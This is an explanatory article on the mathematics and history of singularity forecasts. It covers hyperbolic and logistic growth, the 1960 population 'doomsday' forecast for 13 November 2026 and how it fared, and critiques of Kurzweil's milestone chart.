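# Singularity forecasts: the criticisms, and how to tell extrapolation from prophecy

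## What a singularity forecast is and how a curve yields a date

A singularity forecast gives a date, or a range of dates, for a technological singularity, a supposed future event in which machine-driven progress outruns human understanding or control. Authors define the event in different ways. Most forecasts start from an index, a measured quantity with a recorded history, such as world population, economic output, the number of calculations a dollar buys, or the performance of AI systems on a set of tasks. The forecaster fits a curve to the record, extends it beyond the last data point and reads off a year. People have made such forecasts for more than a century, and in 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that the singularity had already begun.

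Critics say the predicted year depends less on the historical record than on the curve and index the forecaster chose, and sometimes on what the forecaster hopes for. To judge that criticism, a reader needs to know which event the forecaster means and some basic mathematics of growth.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point in time at which a formula gives an infinite value. The formula 100/(10 − t) gives 10 in year 0, 20 in year 5 and 100 in year 9, but no finite value in year 10. No population, economy or computer can be infinite, so a formula like this must stop describing them accurately at or before its singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. Researchers mostly take such a date as a sign that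 some effect missing from the model must become dominant before then.

### Three meanings of the word

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to technology. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Theodore Modis, a physicist, forecaster and persistent critic of singularity forecasts, emphasizes the word "appearance" and takes the remark to hint at an illusion.

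The forecasts use the word in three later senses. The first comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who called it an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good held that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

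In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the singularity as a limit of prediction, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would be caused by greater-than-human intelligence, to which he saw four routes: AI programs, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, so he based his timing on its steady progress. A fellow writer had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

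The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a merger of humans and machines. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects that around 2045 people will extend their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud and multiply their computing power by millions. He calls the term a metaphor and says that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

These are different events, and in one respect they conflict. Good's machine leaves people behind, whereas Kurzweil expects people to improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt. The events can also have different dates. Kurzweil, for example, puts human-level AI in 2029, sixteen years before his singularity. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tyler quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguishes three other meanings: extremely fast technological development, the creation of superhuman AI, and a horizon beyond which prediction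 fails. Tyler would drop the word "singularity" and return to Good's "intelligence explosion". If a forecast gives a year without saying which event it means, readers can't check it when the year arrives.

### Four kinds of growth

Four growth laws cover nearly all the forecasts. In the formulas below, A is the level of the index, A₀ is its starting level, t is time, k is a constant that sets the speed of growth, and dA/dt is the amount A grows per unit of time.

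| Growth | Law | Level at time t | Doubling time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | A₀e^(kt) | constant | no |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA^p, with p above 1 | C/(T − t)^(1/(p − 1)) | shrinks by a fixed fraction | yes, at date T |
| Double exponential | dA/dt = kA log A | A₀^(e^(kt)) | shrinks, but ever more gradually | no |
| Logistic | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | K/(1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)) | lengthens | no, levels off at K |

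A quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its size, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. Its value is finite at every date, however steep the curve looks.

In hyperbolic growth, the yearly gain rises proportionally faster than the level (C in the table is a constant). With p = 2, an index that has doubled gains four times as much per year, so its next doubling takes half as long. For any p, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter whenever p is above 1. Models of AI research use the same law, with p as the strength of the feedback.

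Double exponential growth lies between these two. Its doublings also get shorter, but after a while they shrink roughly like 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. The sum of such fractions grows without limit, so an infinite number of doublings takes an infinite time. Ord notes that Kurzweil found this law more plausible than the hyperbolic one because it has no date of infinity. Double exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse because both bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line. Rising growth rates alone are not evidence of a singularity. Ord gives the case of an index that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern went on, the index would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is slower than a double exponential and also finite at every date, even though the first few months look like a run-up to infinity.

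Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out almost exactly exponential because the term A/K is negligible while the index A is far below its ceiling K. The relative growth rate has halved by the time the index reaches half the ceiling, and growth stops at the ceiling.

The shape of a record can also depend on the scale of the index. Researchers rate chess programs in Elo points, and Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating an opponent. Steady progress in Elo points is therefore exponential progress in the odds. Ord points out that if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite at the same date, so this change of scale cannot create or remove a singularity. But it can turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential or slower growth.

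### How doublings add up to a date

Suppose that the next doubling of an index takes time d, and that every later doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the one before. The total time for all of them is S = d + dq + dq² + dq³ and so on without end. Multiplying every term by q gives the same series without its first term, so qS = S − d, and therefore

S = d/(1 − q).

For any q below 1, this time is finite, even though it contains infinitely many doublings. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff built such a forecast, which Ord retells. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI programs then take over the work of making computers faster. After one doubling, the programs run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. With d = 2 and q = ½, all the doublings together take four years.

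A small example shows how much the forecast depends on q. An index doubles in 1.5 years and then doubles again in 1 year. One forecaster assumes that every later doubling will also take 1 year. Ten doublings multiply the index by 1,024, so thousandfold growth takes about 10 years, and the index never becomes infinite. Another forecaster assumes that each doubling will take two thirds as long as the one before, as the latest did. Then q is 2/3, the next doubling takes 2/3 of a year, and the index becomes infinite in (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 years. A third pattern fits both observations as exactly as the second. The times 1.5 and 1 are 3/2 and 3/3, so the next ones could be 3/4, 3/5, 3/6 and so on. Thousandfold growth would then take about four years, and the index would never become infinite.

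Even if a forecaster has guessed the right pattern, a record this short gives an unreliable date. If the second doubling really took 1.1 years, about five weeks more than the measured value, the same two-step rule puts infinity three years away instead of two. If it took 1.2 years, infinity is nearly five years away.

Ord gives a general test for whether a curve has a singularity. At any level of the index, the time needed for a small further gain is that gain divided by the speed of growth at that level. If the sum of these times over all levels from the present one to infinity is finite, the curve has a singularity, and the sum is the time remaining. Almost all of the sum concerns levels that nobody has observed, where slower growth in one stretch can make up for faster growth in another. Ord therefore concludes that measurements over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity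 unless the analyst assumes the form of the growth law beforehand. He still counts measurements as limited evidence.

An exponential curve yields a date only when the forecaster chooses a threshold, a level of the index that matters for some separate reason, and computes when the curve will cross it. Vinge used the human brain as the threshold for hardware and acknowledged that its level was very uncertain. He reports that at a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most put parity ten to forty years away. Others conjectured that single neurons compute far more than researchers generally believed, which might put computers a factor of ten billion short. If, for illustration, computing power doubles every 18 months, the same curve covers a factor of a thousand in 15 years and a factor of ten billion in about 50.

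### What an early record leaves open

The most common objection to all these dates is that real growth turns into an S-curve. Modis argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that every exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. Ord accepts that growth, including hyperbolic growth, will probably hit a ceiling, but he adds that a model may still be right over an enormous range of levels before it fails. The disagreement is over how high the ceiling is, and the early data provide almost no information about it.

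An index at level 1 might have a ceiling of 100 or 10,000. Under the logistic law, its relative growth rate is k(1 − A/K), which is 0.99k with the lower ceiling and 0.9999k with the higher one. A measurement error of 2 or 3% would completely hide this difference of less than 1%. If the index would double once a year without a ceiling, the lower ceiling adds about four days to the doubling time at level 1, and the higher one adds about an hour. Yet the first curve reaches half its ceiling after 6.6 years and the second after 13.3, and their final levels differ by a factor of 100. Knowing that growth must stop therefore does little to help either sceptics or enthusiasts predict when, so it doesn't justify announcing an imminent plateau or ignoring the possibility of one.

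Some forecasters have looked for a landmark on the curve instead. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote of the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive, and placed the present close to it. But an exponential has no knee. It multiplies by the same factor in every interval of the same length, so any two stretches of equal length have the same shape once rescaled. Modis draws the same exponential with four different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7. Similarly, if an index doubles annually, a twenty-year chart shows it below 1% of its final level in year 13, so the line looks almost flat until then and seems to take off only afterwards. If the chart ends at year 13 instead, the apparent take-off moves to some time after year 6. Whatever year such a chart ends, explosive growth seems to have begun only recently.

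Modis still tried to use the knee to estimate how much growth follows it. He marked the point where three records had, in his opinion, begun to look explosive, and compared it with the ceiling of the matching S-curve. World population in 1950 was at 28% of a fitted ceiling of 9 billion, American oil production at 10% of its ceiling, and the number of transistors on Intel's chips at about 3%. He inferred that a quantity grows by a factor of less than 100 after its knee. The inference fails by his own argument. He concedes that historians who date the population explosion to the seventeenth century would get 8% where he gets 28%, and at least two of his three ceilings were forecasts when he wrote.

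A last source of false confidence is R², a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely a curve accounts for the variation in a set of data. Kurzweil prints high R² values on his exponential fits. Modis objects that R² cannot identify the right curve, and gives the example of a line that misses its data badly even though the two are perfectly correlated. This is possible because correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall in proportion, not how far apart they are. The usual method, least-squares fitting, prevents this problem. But the wrong kind of curve can still have a very high R², which is a more serious weakness.

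An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 can produce the yearly readings 1, 1.98, 3.88, 7.48, 13.9 and 24.4. An exponential fitted to these six readings, as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, has an R² of 0.999. Five years after the last reading, the exponential reaches about 640 and the S-curve reaches 91. Modis recommends using chi-square instead of R², which weighs each gap between curve and data against the known measurement error. Chi-square is better, but it can distinguish two curves only where they differ by more than that error, and early in the record an exponential and an S-curve do not.

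### Henry Adams's forecast of 1909

The terms extrapolation, prophecy and hype recur in disputes over these dates. Extrapolation extends a measured pattern beyond the data, under stated conditions and with an error range. Prophecy is a claim about the future that is made without conditions or that no observation could count against. This contrast between extrapolation and prophecy owes something to the philosopher Karl Popper. Hype means public claims about a technology that exceed the evidence and serve to attract attention, money or support.

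One text can contain both extrapolation and prophecy. Vinge was extrapolating when he gave a range of years and said that, if he were wrong, people would see hardware progress level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate their work. But he gave no testable conditions for his claim that the singularity will happen if it can.

The American historian Henry Adams mixed the two much earlier. *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (Adams, 1909) treats human thought as a current that passes through phases, as ice turns to water and water to steam. Adams had the impression that society's use of energy had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, or ten doublings in a century, and he looked to physics for a law of such acceleration. He settled on a "law of squares", in which the average motion of each phase is the square of that in the phase before. Each phase therefore lasts,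 in years, the square root of the length of the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years gives way to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and then to an Electric Phase of about 17 and a half years, until 1917. An "Ethereal" Phase of about four years then brings thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

Adams also considered a Mechanical Phase that lasts a hundred years longer, to 2000. That phase would last 400 years, the next would last 20 (the square root of 400), and the final one about 4.5 (the square root of 20). The end then comes in the second half of 2024, which agrees with his "about 2025". He called the effect of the extra century on the last term negligible. The final phase does grow by only a few months, but its end date moves by more than a hundred years. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the year chosen for the end of the Mechanical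 Phase, and Adams allowed that a physicist might put that year around 1870. By his own rule, thought would then have reached its limit in about 1890, nineteen years before he finished the essay.

The rule also doesn't lead to a final date. After four years come phases of about two years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years. Repeated square roots settle towards one year, so the phases never fit into a finite time as Solomonoff's doublings do. Adams stopped after the fourth phase. He was modest about the scheme and left it to physicists to "assign new values" to the variables if the facts did not agree, but this also meant that no single fact could count heavily against the rule. He seems not to have noticed that the square root also makes the result depend on the unit of time. If he had counted the 300 years as 3,600 months, the Electric Phase would have lasted 60 months and the Ethereal Phase not quite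 eight, so the end would have fallen in 1905, whereas counting in decades puts it in 1978.

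## The 1960 population forecast for 13 November 2026

Half a century after Adams, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published a date based on measured numbers. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) predicted that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Their singularity is purely mathematical and doesn't involve machines. But the date has now passed, and governments count people fairly carefully, so the prediction allows an unusually complete test of a forecast from hyperbolic growth.

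### A growth law for people who cooperate

The paper starts from the population's growth rate per head, the birth rate minus the death rate, which its authors call productivity. If this rate is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that it falls as the population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. This assumption produces the logistic curve, which fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

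Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might differ because they can communicate and form coalitions. In the language of game theory, a sufficiently connected population stops being a crowd of competitors and becomes a single player whose opponent is nature. More people then mean a more effective coalition, fewer deaths and better living conditions, so productivity rises with numbers. They proposed "tentatively" that

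growth rate = a₀N^(1/k), and so dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

where N is world population and a₀ and k are constants to be found from data. This is hyperbolic growth with p = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant and t₀ is the date of infinity. When k is 1, numbers double each time the period left before t₀ halves.

The authors had population totals but no measure of communication or cooperation, and any cause that raised the growth rate in proportion to population would have produced the same curve. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, accepts that the feedback may be real, since larger populations produce more knowledge and knowledge improves survival. But he explains in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that the growth of recent centuries came mainly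 from falling mortality, especially among children. Once few children die, a further fall in child mortality adds few people, so this source of growth runs out.

### From 24 estimates to one Friday

A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after the authors had discarded those that seemed merely to copy one another. They used least squares to find the three unknowns:

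- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root mean square deviation, a typical gap between an estimate and the curve, was about 7%.

The result for t₀ is a range of eleven years, from May 2021 to May 2032, or about four thousand days. The title names one of those days, Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911, and according to Kosmo (2026), an Austrian news site, he picked the day from within the range for its symbolism. It is close to the central value, 2026.87, which falls on 14 November. But a hundredth of a year is more than three days, so the data could not have identified a single day.

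That was a joke, and most readers could see it. The ±5.50 years is more misleading, because it looks like a serious statement of uncertainty. It measures only how much the scatter in the estimates could shift the date if the hyperbolic law is correct and holds until the end. Most of the 24 estimates also carry little information about the date. In the year 1000, a singularity in 2027 was 1,027 years away and one in 2100 was 1,100 years away. The difference is 7%, the same as the typical scatter, so only estimates from the last few centuries are useful for distinguishing the two dates.

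To show that their method was reliable, the authors claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population evidence available to each. They did not print the calculations. The errors are about a quarter of the time then left until doomsday for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and a seventh for Napoleon. If the claim is right, the date does not depend only on the last few points in the record. But the authors measured the errors against 2027, a date from their own curve, so the agreement between early and late fits shows only that the record is consistent. To test prediction, they could have fitted the curve to data up to 1800 and compared it with the population of 1900 or 1950.

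Later data make the claim about the two earlier rulers look doubtful. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted modern population estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found two regimes. Until about 1700 the population followed a slower law whose singularity lies in the year 3130. Growth then became about four times as fast for a given population, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. On his figures, an adviser to Elizabeth I would have forecast a date about eleven centuries after 2026. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, so this does not settle what she could have calculated, but it shows how much the claim depends on the estimates used.

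The authors also took comfort from having to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That figure measures time, counted from year 0, whereas the population is extrapolated from under 3 billion to infinity. Run backwards, the curve reaches a single human being about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. The authors explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back, but they did not consider that it might also weaken in the future.

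### The quarrel with the demographers

*Science* printed several rounds of letters about the paper. In 1961 Ansley Coale, a leading demographer, wrote that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. The authors replied that they wanted to show that fertility and mortality alone do not explain human population growth, though they might explain that of fruit flies. They advised Coale to ask a physicist for help if the equations still confused him.

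The demographers' main objection was better than this exchange suggests. They pointed out that the doubling time cannot shrink indefinitely, if only because a pregnancy lasts nine months. The formula's doubling time does not fall below nine months until the middle of 2025, but fertility sets an earlier limit. Even if a fifth of all people were women able to bear children, each had a child every year and nobody died, the population would grow by only 20% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from the end of 2021.

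The infinity comes partly from treating population as a smooth curve. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives the same hyperbola from a model in which growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people. The model reaches infinity only in its continuous approximation. If the population changes in separate steps, as real populations do, it is finite at every date. That doesn't make the forecast any more plausible, because the population still explodes to absurdly large numbers.

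In 1962 the three authors published another piece in *Science*, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use the two words for different claims. A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions about births and deaths. A forecast adds the claim that those assumptions will hold. Events can therefore prove a forecast wrong, but a projection is wrong only if its author miscalculated.

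The 1960 paper contains both projections and forecasts. Its subtitle is a projection, because it makes an infinite population conditional on growth continuing as before. But two claims in the text are forecasts. One is that "we can predict doomsday within approximately ten years". The other, made "with considerable confidence", is that technology will keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations. Defending a failed claim as a projection is fair only if the claim included its condition from the start.

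### Ahead of schedule, then behind

The formula N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99 gives a population for every year before the forecast date, so it could be tested before 2026. The table compares its values at the start of each year with estimates of the actual population. The 1990 estimate is the United Nations count given by Cohen (1992) in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*. Those for 1994, 1997 and 2023 come from Moffett (1994), Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) and Yakovenko, respectively. The others are rounded UN estimates.

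| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) | Growth rate in the formula (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 | 14 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26 |

For three decades the forecast seemed accurate, or even too low. In 1975, when there were already more people than the formula predicted, James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. Umpleby's list of the main texts in the debate, *Papers on World Population*, includes his own 1987 letter to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster*, the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than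 most demographers' forecasts.

These checks compared population levels, which can stay close to the predicted curve long after the growth behind them has changed. The predicted date of infinite population depends on the growth rate continuing to rise. From 1960 to 1975 the population grew by about 2% a year, faster than the formula predicted. From 1975 to 1990 it grew by about 1.7% a year, while the formula predicted a rise from 1.9% to 2.7%. Because of the lead built up in the first period, population was still ahead of schedule when Umpleby reported on it, even though the growth rate had already stopped rising.

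Between 1990 and 1997 world population growth averaged about 1.3% a year, while the central formula required 2.7% at the start of that period and over 3% at the end. Even with the singularity at the latest date in the forecast's error range, May 2032, growth would have had to be at least 2.3% throughout. The forecast had therefore failed by the late 1990s, about thirty years before the predicted date. A few years' growth might seem too little evidence, but later population levels confirmed the failure. In 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population.

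Writers disagree about when the forecast began to fail, mainly because they look at different quantities. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives the earliest date, saying that growth began to leave the hyperbolic path within a few years of the 1960 paper. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says that the divergence became evident from the late 1970s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that population fell behind the formula around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead of it in 1994. This difference is trivial, since the formula and the actual population agreed to within a percent or two in both years. Yakovenko sees a departure only after 2000, because he looks at a graph of 1/N, where N is population, on which hyperbolic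 growth is a straight line.

Assuming a constant growth rate after 1960 would have been much simpler and given a far better forecast than the hyperbola, even though the hyperbola fitted two thousand years of history well. The formula gave a growth rate of 1.48% a year in 1960. At that constant rate, the population would have reached about 7.5 billion by November 2026, about a tenth below the actual number, which Kosmo gives as about 8.3 billion. Some of that accuracy is luck, because growth was first faster and then slower than 1.48%.

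### Other curves and other dates

Later authors have fitted hyperbolic curves to population data and obtained different dates. If the hyperbolic law were a fixed property of human populations, better data should have made the date more certain. *Hominid evolution* (2010) fits a simple hyperbola that becomes infinite in about 2040 and agrees well with the data before 2000. Yakovenko obtains 2030 from data for 1700 to 2000. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* invites readers to adjust the curve, and says that an exponent k of 1.17 with a singularity in about 2100 also gives "a reasonably nice fit".

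Some of this movement reflects new data, since the later authors knew that growth had slowed. Yakovenko reports that the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette isolated the effect of the curve by fitting different curves to the same data, which ran up to 2000. They chose singularity years of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found best-fitting exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. Yakovenko calls the three years arbitrary and argues that, given the scatter in the data, all three exponents are consistent with a value of 1. This argument supports the simple hyperbola, which has an exponent of 1, but it also implies that the data cannot distinguish exponents whose dates lie twenty years apart, whereas the 1960 paper claimed a total range of eleven years.

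Changing the growth law has a larger effect. The physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko used an equation from the study of glass, in which the growth rate rises exponentially with population. In an early version of their paper, *2064 global population crisis scenario predicted by the most general dynamic model* (2025), they warned that a doomsday like von Foerster's could come "as early as 2078" if growth followed a pattern like that of past decades. In the latest version, *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025), the same scenario comes as early as 2053. They add that growth departed from this pattern around 1970, so they do not expect the scenario unless the pattern returns.

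Ord's general test also gives the time to infinity for this equation, so it can be applied to their published constants. The constants they fitted to 1929–1978 give about 124 years from 1929, which reproduces their date of 2053. The constants they fitted to 1780–1948 give about 362 years from 1780, or 2142. The same equation therefore gives dates almost ninety years apart when fitted to two overlapping periods.

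Forecasts of decline deserve the same scrutiny. Yakovenko expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 rather than become infinite. He changes the formula so that 1/N turns back just before it reaches zero. The new formula fits the years since 2000, but it puts the peak exactly where the singularity was and makes the curve symmetrical about it, so population would fall to about 5.8 billion in 2062, roughly its level in the late 1990s. UN projections have it rising to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko uses World Bank counts, which run slightly below the UN's, so the 8.3 billion people reported in 2026 do not yet refute his forecast. Population counts in the early 2030s will show which curve is closer.

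### Did the warning defeat itself?

TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster used the equation as an attention-getting way to show that ever-faster growth must end in trouble. He and his co-authors did not expect the population to become infinite. They argued that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology had always kept food supplies up with population growth. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. This would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one of the means already under discussion.

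The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. This is almost exactly the cut the forecasters wanted, and many people have concluded that the forecast failed because people heeded it. Some forecasts do fail this way. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* gives the example of warnings about the ozone layer, which led governments to restrict the pollution responsible.

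For population, the case is weaker. In the Russian magazine *Expert*, the sociologist Viktor Levashov argues that births fell because wealth and women's education lowered the number of children people wanted, and because governments, above all in China and South-East Asia, pushed the number down further with policies that drew on fear of the scenario von Foerster had described. Warnings could have lowered births through these policies. But the fear had many sources, so this history doesn't isolate the effect of one paper. Another source was Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which responded to the same apparently runaway growth, according to Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024).

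The timing also counts against the idea. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, dates the peak of the growth rate to the early 1960s, and no article published in November 1960 could have changed the world's birth rate that quickly. Ediev adds that people seem to have had a "peoplo-stat" already, because surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children. Fertility would probably have fallen a long way without any warning, though public alarm may have sped up the fall in countries with strict birth-control policies.

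"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" deserves some credit for stating the remedy and its size before the event. A forecaster who says only after a failure that the warning must have worked gives no one anything to check. But a fall in births of the right size would be consistent both with people heeding the warning and with their simply wanting smaller families. Telling these apart would require evidence that the people who changed their behaviour, or the governments that pressed them to, did so because of the forecast.

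### How the day passed

On 12 and 13 November 2026, the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a conference on the sense and nonsense of predicting the end of the world. Yakovenko organised it. *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* lists among the topics the mathematics of singularities, the approaching population peak and, with some humour, the need to shift doomsday from time to time. Hindustan Times reports that the speakers also debated whether warnings of catastrophe prevent it or make it more likely.

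The equation from *Science* reached a wider audience on social media because its date falls on a Friday the 13th. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) reproduced a post that called the paper a forecast that had helped to prove itself wrong. The newspaper wrote that the equation assumed growth at the 1960 rate, and UA.News wrote that it assumed exponential growth. Both descriptions leave out the rising growth rate, which is the only reason the formula gives a date on which the population becomes infinite.

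*Science* also revisited its old paper. Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote there that the mathematics was sound but that the paper mistook a temporary demographic change for a timeless law. To show that current fears of depopulation can rest on the same mistake, he calculated that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108 if Japan's natural decrease of 0.77% a year were universal, as quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung. Simple compounding from 8.3 billion would still leave about two million people then, so he must have used some other rule, but he meant the date as a parody and considers it unlikely. He gives the same warning about technology and AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without implying endless acceleration.

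## Kurzweil's chart of milestones in the history of life and technology

Kurzweil's best-known chart is based on a list of the most important events since life began. Someone has to choose those events, whereas the 1960 forecast at least started from something that governments count. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, titled the chart "Countdown to Singularity" and placed about twenty events on it, including the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion (when the main animal body plans appeared), the first mammals, spoken language, agriculture, printing and the personal computer.

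Each dot on the chart represents an event. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step changes the number of years by a factor of ten. The dots lie close to a straight line. It runs from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells down to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil takes the line as evidence that evolution has accelerated continually and that technology continued smoothly from biology.

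On these axes, a line falling at 45 degrees means that the wait between one event and the next is always the same fraction of the first event's age. A later list by Modis, which Kurzweil also plotted, shows this pattern. It includes milestones 4 billion, 2.1 billion and 1 billion years ago and, near the other end, 223, 100 and 50 years before 2000. On average, each milestone is a little less than half as old as the one before.

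### Time measured back from the present

Part of the slope comes from the axes. If an event happened a thousand years ago, the next event cannot have come ten thousand years later, because that would be in the future. No dot can therefore lie above the line where the time to the next event equals the event's age, so almost half of the chart has to stay empty. The other half has room for old events that were soon followed by another great event, such as two upheavals a thousand years apart in the Cambrian period. But geologists can seldom date such ancient events that precisely, and people who compile lists tend to merge them.

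The axes account for only part of the slope. If 28 events were spread evenly over four billion years, consecutive events would be about 140 million years apart, and the dots would form a level row. The line falls because the list contains events of every age, from billions of years to a few decades.

Measuring back from the present also makes the present the date at which the waits between milestones shrink to zero. The blogger Kevin Drum noted in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) that the chart stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a log-log plot, because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. He wrote that the plot shows only that acceleration has occurred.

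The writer Kevin Kelly took Drum's point further. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he argues that any such chart puts the singularity at "now", whenever someone draws it. By his reasoning, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid". He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that its effects differ. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas a doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world.

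Kurzweil is right that the chart cannot be extended into the future, but that means nobody can read a date from its "countdown". His reply also doesn't quite answer Drum, who extended the chart only to a month before the present. A pattern that had held for billions of years should have given sensible waits between milestones from 1975 to 2005 as well. It gave absurd ones because the axis makes the waits shrink to zero at the date the chart was drawn. If they reached zero in 2029 instead, as in one fit described below, the wait in 2005 would have been about twelve years rather than a week.

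### Who chose the events

Many of the dots follow a single branch of the tree of life. Kurzweil lists the mammals, the primates, the apes, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group belongs to the one before it, so it can't be older. The dates would also crowd towards the present if a zoologist listed the mammals, the carnivores, the cats and the genus *Felis*, so the crowding isn't evidence that evolution has been speeding up.

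Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had picked events to fit his trend line. To argue that the line does not depend on his own choices, he plotted fifteen lists of key events on one chart, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in their events and dates, so the points spread into a thicker line, but the trend is still clear.

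The lists are less independent than they appear on the chart. Modis had collected them for his own research, and two of the fifteen are labelled "Modis 2002" and "Modis 2003". Modis (2012) says in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that only twelve were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer had sent his milestones without dates, so Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he says the other twelve heavily biased both this list and Boyer's. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates of its own, while most of the others covered the part of history their compilers specialised in.

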